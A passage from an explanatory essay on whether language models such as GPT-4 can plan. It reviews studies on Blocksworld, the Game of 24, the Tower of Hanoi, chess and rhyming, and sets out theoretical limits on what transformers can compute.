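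*RLVR-World* (2025) gives GPT-4's accuracy on this test as 73.9% when the action changed nothing, 51.6% when it changed something and 64.8% overall. These figures imply that nothing changed in about 59% of cases, so a program that always answered "nothing changes" would score about 59%, not far below GPT-4. The 51.6% figure is more useful for judging planning because a plan consists mostly of actions that change something. At that rate, if errors were independent, GPT-4 would get three such steps in a row right about 14% of the time.

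*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* later used 31 games from the same family to test longer predictions by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers took a winning sequence of actions, ran the first part in the real game and had the model simulate the rest. The model had to predict the final score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won.

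Accuracy fell as the model had to simulate a larger share of the sequence. But games with more steps weren't necessarily harder, since difficulty depended more on a few critical steps and the model's knowledge of the subject. The test used only winning sequences, so a model that always predicted a win would get two of the three answers right.

GPT-4o was better at suggesting actions. In most of the games, its ten suggestions usually included the right action out of roughly 800 possible ones. In another test, the models planned by choosing an action, predicting the next state and continuing from there. Success generally fell as the plans got longer, but the models followed only one suggestion at each step, so they never had to compare alternatives.

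### What happens when a program keeps track of the alternatives?

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an outside program to make GPT-4 compare alternatives. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They took 100 relatively hard games from a website that ranks games by how long people take to solve them.

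The state in this game is just the list of numbers that are left. An action combines two of them into one, so every game takes three actions. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution goes as follows:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

A player can easily lose on the first step. For example, 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. Even after the correct first step, only one second step works. Adding 4 and 10, for instance, leaves 4 and 14, which can't make 24 either.

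A model that writes out one solution from start to finish has to avoid these dead ends without having explored them. In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 instead proposes several next steps and writes down the numbers each would leave. In separate calls, it rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether it could still lead to 24. The program keeps the most promising results and prompts GPT-4 to continue from them.

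GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. The same model did the arithmetic in both cases, so an inability to predict the result of a step can't explain the low score. The improvement came from considering several possible steps, judging where each led and dropping the bad ones.

This search takes a lot of computation. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 partial solutions per game and called the model four times for each, for a total of about 280 calls. The search is also shallow, because three actions always finish the game, and each state is compact, with at most four numbers.

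*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) tests a method that leaves out the program. The prompt demonstrates a search, and the model writes out its own, including dead ends, in one answer. The study used the same 100 games, and its error analysis found that the model needed to get better at recognising and reporting a solution it had reached. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) describes the original results as showing that this method can outperform Tree of Thoughts. If so, a language model can sometimes run a short search itself once a prompt has shown it how.

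### Can separate calls to GPT-4 make a planner?

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work further. Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner, makes a separate call to GPT-4 for each part of planning. In its full form, it chooses a move like this:

1. One call proposes two possible moves.
2. Another checks them against the rules and sends back any that are illegal.
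3. Another predicts the state after each move.
4. The system repeats these steps from each predicted state, so that it looks two moves ahead.
5. Another call estimates how many moves would remain from each final state.
6. The program chooses the first move of the most promising sequence.

Two more calls set an intermediate goal and determine when the system has reached it. The program that connects the calls contains no information about the puzzle.

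The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The chain-of-thought prompts included solved examples with intermediate steps.

| Task | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, solved examples | GPT-4, chain of thought | Modular planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step routes in a graph | 75 | 74 | 95 | 100 |
| Three-step routes | 40 | 74 | 79 | 100 |
| Four-step routes | 20 | 42 | 47 | 95 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 42 | 74 |
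| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Logistics | 7 | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The Tower of Hanoi results are the most informative about predicting, searching and checking separately. In the puzzle, a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues replaced the disks with numbers and the pegs with lists so that GPT-4 couldn't just recall a published solution. With three disks, the puzzle has only 27 states, and no starting position needs more than seven moves. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 still failed 89% of the problems.

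The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the modular planner | Three-disk problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74% |
| Without intermediate goals | 50% |
| Without search | 32% |
| Without the check for illegal moves | 27% |

Without the separate call that checks whether moves are legal, 31% of the moves were illegal, compared with none in the complete system. GPT-4 often proposed moves that it could identify as illegal in a separate call, so a missing rule in its world-model can't explain those errors.

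Searching two moves ahead also worked better than searching one (72% against 55% in a separate set of runs), but a third move added computation without improving the score. Adding search doesn't always help. Tree of Thoughts solved only 6% of the three-disk problems on average, less than GPT-4 solved when given ordinary worked examples.

Mondal and colleagues examined six failures from one run with three disks. The errors came from the calls used to propose moves, estimate how close a state was to the goal and set intermediate goals. There were no errors in the calls used to predict the next state and check the rules. In five of the six failures, the system returned to a state it had already visited. On this puzzle, then, GPT-4 predicted the results of moves well enough but failed to use those predictions to choose good moves.

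The researchers contributed more than the design might suggest. They wrote the prompts for each part and gave the call that set intermediate goals a standard strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. The strategy alone doesn't explain the result, since giving it to GPT-4 without examples raised its score only from 11% to 23%.

The system didn't search for the graph routes, Logistics or Mystery Blocksworld, so better search can't explain those gains. On the graph, it mainly proposed the next room and checked that the door existed. When the shortest route was four steps, the routes it found averaged 4.5. It's hard to pick the right door that often without some information about where the doors lead several steps later, so this is one of the better signs that GPT-4 could look ahead a little. But there were only about 20 problems of each length, and GPT-4 might often have found a good route just by heading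 for the way out of the current cluster of rooms.

### Why did newer models go round in circles?

Schepanowski and Ling tried to isolate search by deciding for the models which moves were legal. They used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap, in which a player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The longest problems need 31 moves. They gave 50 puzzles to four models, all newer than GPT-4. Three were reasoning models (GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro) and one was a pure LLM, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct.

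When the models had to write a complete solution, GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles with a prompt that demonstrated a search. Gemini solved at most one and Llama none. Most of Gemini's and Llama's failures involved illegal moves.

In another test, a program listed the legal moves and the model chose one. The program made the move, showed the model the new board and prompted it again, up to 50 times. None of the models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the move limit. It made nearly 47 legal moves on average, but these reduced the tiles' total distance from their correct places by only about six squares.

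Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5-Thinking, which had solved up to 30% of the same puzzles when it could write the whole solution. In the new test, it had to start again after every move, given only the current board and its last move. It could avoid undoing that move but had no record of earlier boards. A perfect planner wouldn't need that record, but one that finds a different imperfect route each time could easily keep returning to the same boards.

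The program in Tree of Thoughts keeps a record of partial solutions from one call to the next. The 8-puzzle test removed that kind of record, so its result shows how much a model can depend on one. We can infer little about GPT-4 from it, because GPT-4 wasn't in the study.

### Can GPT-4 check a plan?

A system that can't search well might still succeed by guessing plans, if it can recognize and reject the bad ones. On PlanBench, GPT-4 judged 58.7% of plans correctly. For an invalid plan, it had to name either the first impossible action and a precondition that didn't hold, or a part of the goal that the plan missed. This is easier than predicting the full final state, because one error is enough to reject a plan. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since a model that called every plan valid would get all the valid ones right.

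In their later study, Valmeekam and colleagues say that language models are no better at checking plans than at making them. That doesn't fit well with GPT-4's PlanBench scores of 58.7% for checking plans and 34.3% for making them, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. The useful question is whether GPT-4's checks are accurate enough to improve its answers.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 checks its own answers on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning problems. GPT-4's performance got much worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when a reliable program checked them. A checker that rejects correct answers can lead the model to replace them with wrong ones.

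How the model checks seems to matter. In the modular planner, GPT-4 judged one move at a time, given the current state, and made no checking errors in the failures that Mondal and colleagues examined. Later models also improved their Blocksworld plans when they checked them by writing out the state after each action. GPT-4 may judge whole plans poorly but single moves well, at least when the state is short.

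### What happens when a reliable program does the checking?

Valmeekam and colleagues used VAL, the program that had scored GPT-4's plans, as the checker. They took 50 problems from each domain, all of which GPT-4 had failed when given one solved example. VAL found the fault in each plan, and GPT-4 then got a new prompt with a description of the fault and a request for another plan. For the earlier three-block plan that stacked A on B too soon, the feedback would be that the hand couldn't pick up B because B wasn't clear. GPT-4 got up to 15 rounds of feedback.

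| Domain | Failed problems that GPT-4 then solved | Average rounds when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

If these 50 problems were typical, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems, 74% of the Logistics problems and 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. Its Blocksworld rate would be higher than the 78% for people, though the people got no feedback from VAL.

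Some of the gain may come from having more attempts. If each retry had an independent 11% chance of solving a failed Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 would solve 82% of these problems within 15 rounds without using VAL's explanations, and the successes would take about six rounds on average. GPT-4's actual successes took fewer rounds, which suggests that the explanations helped, although a mixture of easy and hard problems could produce the same pattern.

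The experiment had no group that got new attempts without explanations. Schepanowski and Ling included such a group, and extra attempts from the last legal position raised Gemini's score on the 8-puzzle from 2% to 18% with no explanation of what had gone wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati similarly found that GPT-4 kept most of the benefit when a reliable checker's only feedback was to try again, so the checker helped mainly by ending the attempts once an answer was correct.

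LPG, the plan-repairing program, also needed fewer search steps in Blocksworld when it started from GPT-4's guesses. The table includes results for random starting plans and for Logistics.

| Starting plan | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 15.8 | 77.5 |
| Random, with the same length as GPT-4's plan | 20.07 | 144.39 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 8.9 | 51.3 |

The Logistics figures cover only the 179 problems for which LPG found a plan in fewer than 550 steps. GPT-4's plans contained useful information, because random plans of the same length made the search longer. However, about a third of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were already valid. If LPG needed no steps for those, it needed an average of about 13.6 for the others, not much less than the 15.8 it needed when starting from an empty plan. The repaired plans were also longer, with 10.8 actions in Blocksworld compared with 8.5 when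 LPG started from an empty plan.

These results support the division of labour proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, Kambhampati argues that language models can't plan or check their own plans reliably, but can suggest candidate plans for a program to check. He also thinks they can help write the formal description of a problem or translate it between formats.

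Pairing the model with a checker guarantees that any accepted plan is valid according to the formal description of the problem, which no prompt can do. But someone has to make sure the description is right, and that is easy in Blocksworld but much harder for a company reorganisation. A checker also can't help if the model never suggests a valid plan, as happened with most of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

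### Is GPT-4 planning, or is the program?

In these experiments, the outside program may be doing the planning. Someone who keeps pointing out a model's mistakes can steer it to an answer it would never have found alone. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. VAL gives no deliberate hints, but it supplies a perfect world-model. In Tree of Thoughts, the program decides which partial solutions to keep, and GPT-4 rarely succeeds at the same games without the program.

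The other reading is that GPT-4 has a usable world model but lacks the control to exploit it. The programs in Tree of Thoughts and the modular planner can't add numbers or recognise an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi. They only store states, pass them on and compare ratings. GPT-4 makes every prediction and judges how promising each state is, so the programs would have nothing to search if the model couldn't do those things.

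The VAL results fit neither reading perfectly. VAL works equally well whatever the actions are called, so if it were doing all the planning, GPT-4 should have solved about as many of the problems it had previously failed in Mystery Blocksworld as in ordinary Blocksworld. It solved 5 in Mystery Blocksworld and 41 in ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 therefore contributed something that depended on familiar words, perhaps a sense of which action would fix a given fault. This contribution needn't have been a world-model, though, because VAL did the simulation.

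The two readings agree about GPT-4 on its own. In the most successful systems, GPT-4 supplied the predictions while a program organised the comparison of alternatives. The combined system plans, which is compatible with Lin's claim about pure LLMs and with her suggestion that larger systems built on them could plan inefficiently.

They differ on how fundamental the limit is. If GPT-4 lacks only control, a short program can supply it, and training might too. Kambhampati calls it a big unresolved question how far language models have a robust internal model of the world, because a language model with one could guess a plan, check it and try again. GPT-4 predicted the numbers in the Game of 24 and the states of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi well enough to support a search. In the text games, it correctly predicted only about half of the changed states after a single action, so a program that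 searched through those predictions would mostly compare futures that couldn't happen.

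## Does good chess count against the claim?

In the Game of 24 and the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 did much better when a program kept track of the alternatives for it. Some language models play respectable chess without such help, by reading the list of moves so far and writing the next one. Good chess seems to require looking ahead, and a chess position is far more complicated than a few stacks of blocks. If these models plan their moves, Lin's claim fails in a harder setting than the one Lin describes.

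### How well do language models play?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player about 24%.

The best results come from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, report that it earned a rating of 1755 against other programs on the chess site Lichess, roughly the level of a decent club player. *Debunking the Chessboard* gives a rating of about 1750, based on hundreds of games between GPT models and chess engines. The model could play legal games from start to finish, even after strange openings, but 16% of games contained an illegal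 move. If it made about 40 moves per game, only one move in 230 was illegal.

There is less evidence on GPT-4. Ruoss and colleagues left it out because in an earlier test, Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), it had struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. In informal games from the same year, GPT-4 checkmated an amateur in 22 moves after a deliberately odd opening, and it beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Against a slightly stronger setting it won some pieces, but from move 29 it began writing moves for both sides. In another game it delivered checkmate and then failed to recognise that the game was over. These games are too few to give GPT-4 a rating.

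The format of the prompt matters a lot. Carlini wrote the game in the notation that chess databases use, under a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and had the model continue the text. In the informal games, the chat version of GPT-3.5 usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves when every prompt repeated the whole game. In an ordinary conversation, it could no longer find a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another.

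Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes a test in which the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play Stockfish on low settings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively. According to Willison (2024), Dynomight later got GPT-4o to play almost as well by including three examples of the task in the prompt and having the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own. Repeating the moves adds no information, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill, but an ordinary prompt didn't bring it out. A low chess score for a chat model is therefore weak evidence that it can't play.

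### Why does this look like planning?

Memory alone can't explain chess at this level, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues compared the positions from 10 million games with those from 1,000 games played the following month. Only 14.7% of the positions from the later games had appeared in the earlier ones, mostly in the opening.

A list of moves also doesn't show where the pieces are. After 30 moves by each side, a player without a board has to work through 60 changes of state to know the position. A model that makes one illegal move in 230 must be getting most of these changes right. By comparison, GPT-4 correctly gave the final state for fewer than a third of the Blocksworld action sequences in PlanBench.

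The right move often looks wrong until one considers the moves that follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook. Someone who counted the pieces after Black's reply would see only a lost knight. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the 10,000 puzzles in the test by Ruoss and colleagues, which counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

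### Can a fixed rule play this well?

Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network can play much better than this without any program searching through future moves. (Their paper was first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.) Their network is a transformer, like GPT-4, but it has just 270 million parameters and was trained only on chess.

Its training data came from the 10 million Lichess games, which contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second searching ahead and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer more than 24 years. The network learned to predict the estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), from the position *s* and the move *a*. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best:

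chosen move = the *a* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Nothing in this procedure requires the transition function T. Stockfish did the looking ahead during training, and the network learned to guess the result.

The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against programs. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, rated 1755 against programs, would be expected to score about 4% against the network. In a smaller experiment, a network with 9 million parameters learned only to predict Stockfish's top move, without estimates for other moves. It solved 65.7% of a 1,000-puzzle subset, close to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's score on the full set.

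A language model could have picked up its chess in a similar way. According to an OpenAI paper cited by Willison, GPT-4's training data included chess games. The players had often looked several moves ahead, so a model that learned to predict their moves would get some of the benefit without having to look ahead itself. The comparison isn't exact, because human moves are much worse training data than 15 billion engine estimates, and because the network was given the current board, while a language model has to reconstruct it.

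The network also had a weakness we'd expect from a player without a plan. In positions where many moves win, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. In one published example, it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five, and nothing guaranteed that it would follow the same line on its next turn. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were clearly winning, so outside search contributed slightly to the ratings.

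### How can researchers look for planning inside a network?

"Without search" describes only the program around the network. The network itself does a long calculation, layer by layer, before it produces a move, and it might evaluate future positions along the way. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while networks of the same total size with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% or less. This is consistent with the network using its layers to work through a position in stages, but doesn't prove that it does.

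One of the two main ways to check is *probing*, in which researchers record the network's activations and train a small second model, the probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether a certain square is empty. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the fact. But the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may have computed the fact itself. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network helps rule out the second possibility.

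In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations while the network is running and see how its output changes. If altering the activations that represent a fact changes the answer as changing the fact itself would, the network was using that fact. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require this kind of evidence. They point out that a probe could easily predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task requires no planning.

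### Does Othello-GPT have a world-model?

Othello-GPT, the small network that Lin helped to reverse-engineer, was nearly perfect at naming a legal next move after training on 20 million games, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Its training included no rules and no picture of the board. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), probes can read the whole board from its activations with more than 99% accuracy. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists similar work on networks for chess, checkers and mazes.

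Part of the clear board representation that researchers find may come from the probing method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a test in which probes found traces of a board even in random transformations of the moves, though much weaker and more jumbled. Li, Cao and Cheung raise another doubt in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024). In Othello, someone who knows all the legal moves can work out most of the board. A network that has learned only what it needs to predict legal moves will therefore contain the board anyway, so the probes can't show that it would build a world model if a shortcut were available.

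Othello-GPT's task is to name legal moves, not good ones, so it doesn't need to compare how the game might go after each move. Its success makes it more believable that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct keeps track of a chessboard, but is little evidence of how that model picks a move.

### Does a chess network look ahead internally?

The best evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without search. The network alone still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that this network solved but a weaker version didn't, since they were the most likely to require looking ahead.

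The network stores information separately for each of the 64 squares, so one can test which squares matter. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position in which the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. In the knight example, the knight's destination mattered, as expected. The square where the rook would deliver checkmate on White's next turn also mattered a great deal.

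On average, changing that later square in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most important of the 61 unrelated squares lowered them by an average of 0.55. A single connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, carries information from the later square back to the first one, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

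Jenner and colleagues say they tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and offers evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, though both depend heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned habits can override the look-ahead, so a wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead.

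These findings undermine one simple argument for Lin's claim, namely that a transformer can't look ahead because it produces its answer in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues note that the network built by Ruoss and colleagues is similar to Leela in design and strength, and may also have learned to search internally rather than follow a fixed rule.

But neither Othello-GPT nor Leela is a general language model. Othello-GPT had the same kind of training as GPT-4, but only on Othello games. Leela takes the current board as input and was trained to predict what an earlier version's searches would find. Jenner and colleagues write that their results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs".

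### What do language models keep track of when they plan?

Li and colleagues probed general language models on a planning task. The model reads about a row of containers and the objects in them, and has to rearrange the objects by moving left or right, picking them up and putting them down. The problems take two to six actions. With only a prompt, Llama 2 13B solved 3% of them. After training on up to 50,000 examples, it solved 88%, and in 84% of cases it used the fewest possible actions.

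The researchers distinguished three kinds of information that a model might keep about the world:

- Enough to predict the next state after any action, which means knowing where every object is.
- Enough to tell how good each action is in the long run, like *Q* in the chess network.
- Enough to pick the best next action, and nothing else.

The trained models mostly kept the second and third kinds. Probes could recover which object the model would handle next and its direction, but not the full contents of the containers with much accuracy. So a language model can learn to solve short planning problems while its activations encode what it needs for the next action better than what it would need to simulate the world.

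This may not be a fixed rule, because the probes read the activations from which the model was about to write its next word. When the researchers instead probed the activations over the objects' names, they could recover the locations almost perfectly. A transformer can use the activations from earlier words, so the model may have had access to the full state without copying it forward. The study also tested models trained on this very task, whereas GPT-4, as far as anyone knows, had not been trained on Blocksworld.

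Nobody outside OpenAI can run such probes on GPT-4, because its activations aren't public. For chess, *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting around this by judging a model's representation of the board by the moves that would be legal on it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a language model had prepared for a word before writing it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

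Interventions showed that the model used these planned words. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended in that word 70% of the time, often with a fitting sentence before it. Making the same change at any other point in the text had no effect. The "rabbit" pattern also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, so the model was in some sense working towards its ending. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed some.

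Later work suggests that this ability is limited in other models. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, which aren't strictly pure LLMs because they can also write long reasoning. In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word that follows. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, was consistently right. A pattern for "accountant" was already active in that model, and removing the pattern made "an" less likely.

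Couplets were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and substituting a different rhyme sound changed the ending in about 40% of cases. But the earlier words in the line did little to lead up to the ending. When the researchers removed the last word from lines written with the old and new rhyme sounds, then steered the model towards the new sound, it rhymed equally often after both. The model usually seemed to write most of the line before using the first line's rhyme to choose the ending.

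Other studies from 2026 only partly agree. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion rely on the last word of the first line throughout, even though information about the rhyme is also present at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026), a different paper, tested 23 open models and found that in all of them, interventions changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The studies may disagree partly because some tests are stricter than others. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change, but required the change to make the new rhyme easier to reach.

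### Is having a target the same as planning?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a target and choose words that lead to it, but model-based planning also requires working out what each action would do to the world. That is trivial in writing, because the only direct effect of adding a word is to make the text one word longer. The model never has to account for an early word making a later one impossible, the way putting block A on block B too soon prevents picking up B. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but as possible endings, not as sequences of actions that the model followed through and compared.

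The table separates these abilities.

| System | General language model? | World-model | Later target | Comparison of futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct playing chess | Yes | Mostly tracks the current board | Not tested | Not tested |
| Othello-GPT | No | Tracks the current board | No evidence | No evidence |
| Chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | Receives the current board | Not tested | None outside the network; not tested inside |
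| Leela's network | No | Represents moves to come | Yes | Some evidence |
| Llama 2 trained on the container task | Yes | Mostly keeps what the next action needs | Yes, the next object | No evidence |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | Two endings, but no evidence of compared sequences |

Only Leela comes close to the full combination, and it learned from search. The chess games count against a stronger claim than Lin's, that pure LLMs have no world-model at all. They would count against her claim if researchers could find representations of the positions that would follow from several different moves inside a model trained on ordinary text, and show that changing one of these representations changes the model's choice of move.

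GPT-3.5's poor results on Blocksworld also give reason to doubt that its chess comes from a general ability to plan. An instruction-tuned version of the model solved only 54 of the 600 Blocksworld problems in PlanBench. A model that could search through chess positions should find those easy, unless its search works only in chess. Skill learned from many recorded games would explain both results, since web text contains plenty of chess games and very few solved Blocksworld problems.

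## Why might next-token training lead to this limit?

GPT-3.5 seems to have learned good chess moves from recorded games without learning a general ability to search. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training on text might have this result. It may be that no setting of the network's internal numbers would let it plan. Or such a setting may exist but training may not find it, in which case different training might remove the limit. Much of the evidence on training comes from small models built for experiments, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

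### Does writing left to right prevent planning?

A language model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change earlier ones. If the right first word depends on the last one, the model has to work out the ending before it starts writing.

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his team at Microsoft Research gave GPT-4 two puzzles of this sort in a study that Bubeck presented as "Sparks of AGI". The computer scientist Cal Newport describes them in a blog post. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to change a single number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. It confidently gave a wrong answer.

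The total has to rise by 14. Adding one to the 7 raises it by 4, adding one to the 4 raises it by 7, and adding one to either 8 raises it by 8. Since 14 is a multiple of 7 but not of 4 or 8, the only whole-number solution is to change the 4 to a 6. A model that begins its new equation with "9 × 4" can no longer complete it correctly.

The other puzzle was to write a poem that made sense and whose last line was the first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

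Newport concludes that models like GPT-4 will never truly plan, because information passes through the network once, without looping back. A reader replied that this is true only while the model produces a single token. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can write down a plan and then follow it. The reader is right about the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes also show that a model can prepare an ending before it gets there. The equation is an ambiguous example too, since Bubeck himself attributed the mistake to weak arithmetic.

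Writing from left to right isn't a limit in principle either. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the probability of any answer *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ to a prompt *p* can be split into a chain of next-token predictions:

P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ | *p*) = P(*r*₁ | *p*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) × … × P(*r*ₙ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁).

A perfect next-token predictor would therefore get the first token right even when that choice depends on the final token, but it would have to do the necessary computation before outputting anything.

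If early commitment were GPT-4's main problem, it should do worst on tasks where a bad first step can't be undone. The Game of 24 fits this prediction, because a wrong first calculation is final and an outside search helped GPT-4 a great deal. Blocksworld doesn't fit, because GPT-4's failed plans broke the rules or left out necessary actions. Every Blocksworld action can be reversed, so a model that only committed too early would take detours but still arrive at a valid plan.

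### How much can a transformer compute per token?

A transformer passes text through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. Each layer can process all the tokens at once, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one has to fit into the available layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this intuition into a theorem. If the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a threshold. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The paper lists planning in general among the problems outside this class, along with solving systems of linear equations. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to levels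 of precision far beyond what is practical.

The theorem covers a single prediction. A model that writes intermediate steps can use each token as a kind of memory, which changes what it can compute. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this change depends on the number of tokens the model writes.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
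|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, but still not whether a route exists in every network of one-way links |
| About *n* | What any finite-state machine computes, meaning a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists in any network of one-way links |
| *n* to any fixed power | Exactly the problems that a conventional program can solve in polynomial time |

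For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the middle rows correspond very roughly to 10, 1,000 and a million written tokens. The negative results mostly depend on unproven but widely believed conjectures, and the positive ones assume a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of written tokens. The model writes a token for each step of the program and looks back at earlier tokens to recover what the program stored.

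None of this explains why GPT-4 fails with three to five blocks. The limits apply only to large enough inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small ones. Five blocks have 866 possible states, so a circuit of fixed depth could store a table of about 750,000 entries that lists a good next action for every pair of current state and complete goal state. "Planning in general" also includes domains far harder than Blocksworld, which has a simple rule that works for any number of blocks.

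The positive results have a limitation too. They prove that suitable settings of the network's numbers exist, not that training would find them.

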